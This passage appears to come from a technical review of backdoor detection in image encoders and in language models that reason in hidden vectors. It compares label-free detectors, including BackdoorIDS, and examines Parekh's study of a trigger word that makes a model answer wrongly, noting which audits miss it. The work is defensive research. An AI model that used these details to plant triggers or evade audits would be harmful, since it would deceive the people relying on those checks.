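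The paper attributes the failure to training on several tasks, which fills the embedding with other strong features. That is plausible, but the paper has no single-task model for comparison, and the share of poison could explain some of the failure. In the transcription test, 500 of 10,500 recordings were poisoned. By the earlier calculation, a group that small must lie about 3.7 standard deviations away before k-means does better by separating it than by cutting the class in half. K-means also failed this way with blended poisoning on CIFAR-10, in a network trained on only one task. Gender differences probably make the problem worse in speech, because they give k-means an even better place to split the class.

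### Audits that need no classes

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn all begin by sorting training data by label, and TED needs a network's predicted class. Someone who downloads an encoder may have neither labelled training data nor predicted classes. Several other ideas still apply because they depend only on embeddings.

DAO, a detector for CLIP's training data, flags images that are isolated in the embedding space. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it caught 78% of BadNets images and 94% of blended ones, but they don't give its false-alarm rate. DECREE instead searches a model for the trigger, looking for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of unrelated images alike. It detected 80% of the models with BadNets backdoors and all of those with blended ones, without flagging a clean model. MMBD, which compares the margins of classes, detected half of the models with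 each type of backdoor and flagged 10% of clean models. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, DECREE's detection rate fell to 10% and MMBD's to 30%.

A third approach examines one input at a time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, gradually cover up a picture and watch its embedding. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into 256 squares and cover them one by one in random order, stopping at three quarters.
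2. Compute an embedding after every step.
3. Take the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a constant s to get a radius.
4. Cluster all the embeddings with DBSCAN, which joins points through chains of neighbours that lie within the radius.
5. Flag the picture if the result has more than one cluster.

The idea is that a working trigger holds the embedding almost still. Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average and s is 5, so the radius is 0.005. When the squares finally cover enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps by 0.3, far more than the radius, and the sequence breaks into two clusters. A clean picture might start with distances of 0.02 and keep changing at about that pace, so a radius of 0.1 holds the sequence together. (These numbers are invented.)

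The test sets contained 5% triggered pictures. LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that uses a CLIP encoder to see.

| Attack | Encoder | Triggered caught | Clean flagged | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 4.5% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 6.9% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 4.1% |
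| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.0% |

The method needs no clean images, labels or training, and it works on both convolutional networks and transformers. DeDe, a competing detector that trains a decoder on outside images, caught only 7% of the triggered pictures for LLaVA-1.5. But the method raises many false alarms. On the CLIP transformer, only about one in six flagged pictures had a trigger, and if just 1 in 1,000 of all pictures had one, that share would be about 0.4%. If every flagged picture counts as an error, clean accuracy falls from 61.4% to 46.9%, a loss Huang and colleagues consider acceptable for the added security. They also report that averaging over more than the first five embeddings brings false alarms close to zero and still catches more triggered pictures than other detectors, so it is unclear why they use five by default.

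The rule for the radius may cause some of these alarms. If the first few squares cover plain sky, a clean picture's embedding will also barely change, and the radius will be tiny.

Huang and colleagues' detection method only needs the embedding to change slowly until the trigger breaks and then quickly. They explain it with a stronger claim, that a trigger takes over the network's attention and leaves the rest of the picture with almost no influence. Even in the CIFAR-10 network where triggered images landed among the airplanes, the images' original content still had some effect. Heavy image compression can remove the difference between the slow and fast change. On the CLIP transformer, detection failed completely when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. None of the five tests used the original BadNets or blended attack, though four used patches and the fifth used a pattern over the whole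 image.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

A language model's output is text, so it often has no fixed classes either. The Mahalanobis detector that worked well on LLaMA needed classes to choose its layers. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied a harder case, where models work out an answer in a series of hidden vectors without writing out the steps. The attacker controls training, and a trigger word makes the model answer wrongly.

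In a small model based on GPT-2, a backdoor reversed the answers to true-or-false logic puzzles. It worked on every triggered puzzle the model could otherwise solve, and the model's accuracy on clean puzzles was 99.5%. The backdoor therefore had two target answers, "true" and "false", rather than one.

Parekh reports that triggered representations contracted sharply, and links this to neural collapse. The evidence is the variance within each answer's group divided by the variance between the groups. For the first hidden vector, this ratio fell from 647,367 in the clean model to 56 in the backdoored one, a factor of about 11,600. But the distance between group centres also rose, from 0.2 to 14.5. If that distance is between the same two groups, the increase alone would lower the ratio by a factor of about 5,300, which means that the variance within the groups only roughly halved and most of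 the change came from the groups moving apart. A ratio of 56 is also far from full collapse, which would give zero.

The ratio didn't track the attack's success rate closely either. In a table of results by epoch, the ratio was 0.4 at a success rate of 81% and 1.0 at 99%.

Parekh then tested several audits of the hidden vectors on a larger maths-solving model, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each activation with a few active features.

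| What the defender has | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No triggered examples | Distance from the centre | 0.001 |
| No triggered examples | k-means clustering | 0.086 |
| No triggered examples | Score along the output direction | 0.47 |
| Clean and triggered samples | Spectral, sparse-autoencoder and clustering tests, best step | at least 0.97 |
| Clean and triggered samples with labels | Linear classifier | 1.00 |

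Parekh describes the first three tests as near chance, but only the third was. An AUROC of 0.001 means that almost every triggered input lay closer to the centre than almost every clean one, so the same test would score 0.999 if reversed. The airplane network showed the same pattern, but weaker. A test that flagged inputs either too close to the centre or too far from it would probably have worked here without any knowledge of the trigger.

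The second group of tests requires a defender who already suspects a particular trigger and can run inputs with and without it. Even then, the sparse autoencoder scored between 0.32 and 0.46 at three of the six hidden vectors. Tests on the whole series scored at least 0.99.

In the GPT-2 model, activation clustering scored 0.555. A spectral test scored 0.992 when the backdoor was only partly trained, but 0.587 after training finished. The score fell because the direction of greatest variance then matched the difference between true and false. Whitening fixed the same problem in image classifiers.

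Removing a single direction disabled most backdoors in vision transformers, but it didn't work here. The attack success rate stayed at 100% even when Parekh used the true trigger labels to find the direction.

Parekh also proves that a backdoor in such a model always leaves a trace that a linear test can find. If the attack ever succeeds and the model is ever right, the difference between two of the model's output weight vectors separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean one. This guarantees very little, because inputs that get different answers must differ in their scores anyway. The proof also doesn't cover clean inputs whose correct answer is the attacker's, which are the closest equivalent to real members of a target class.

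Hidden vectors can still reveal an attack when the model answers correctly. With a weaker backdoor that succeeded 63% of the time, all 200 triggered puzzles had altered hidden vectors, but the model answered 74 of them correctly. If a defender has the original model's word embeddings, the check that takes the least compute is to compare them with the suspect model's word by word, without running the model. This attack stores its trigger in the embedding of one word, which moves by about 0.5 to 2.0 from its original position. An attacker who only poisons the training text might not change any single word's embedding so clearly.
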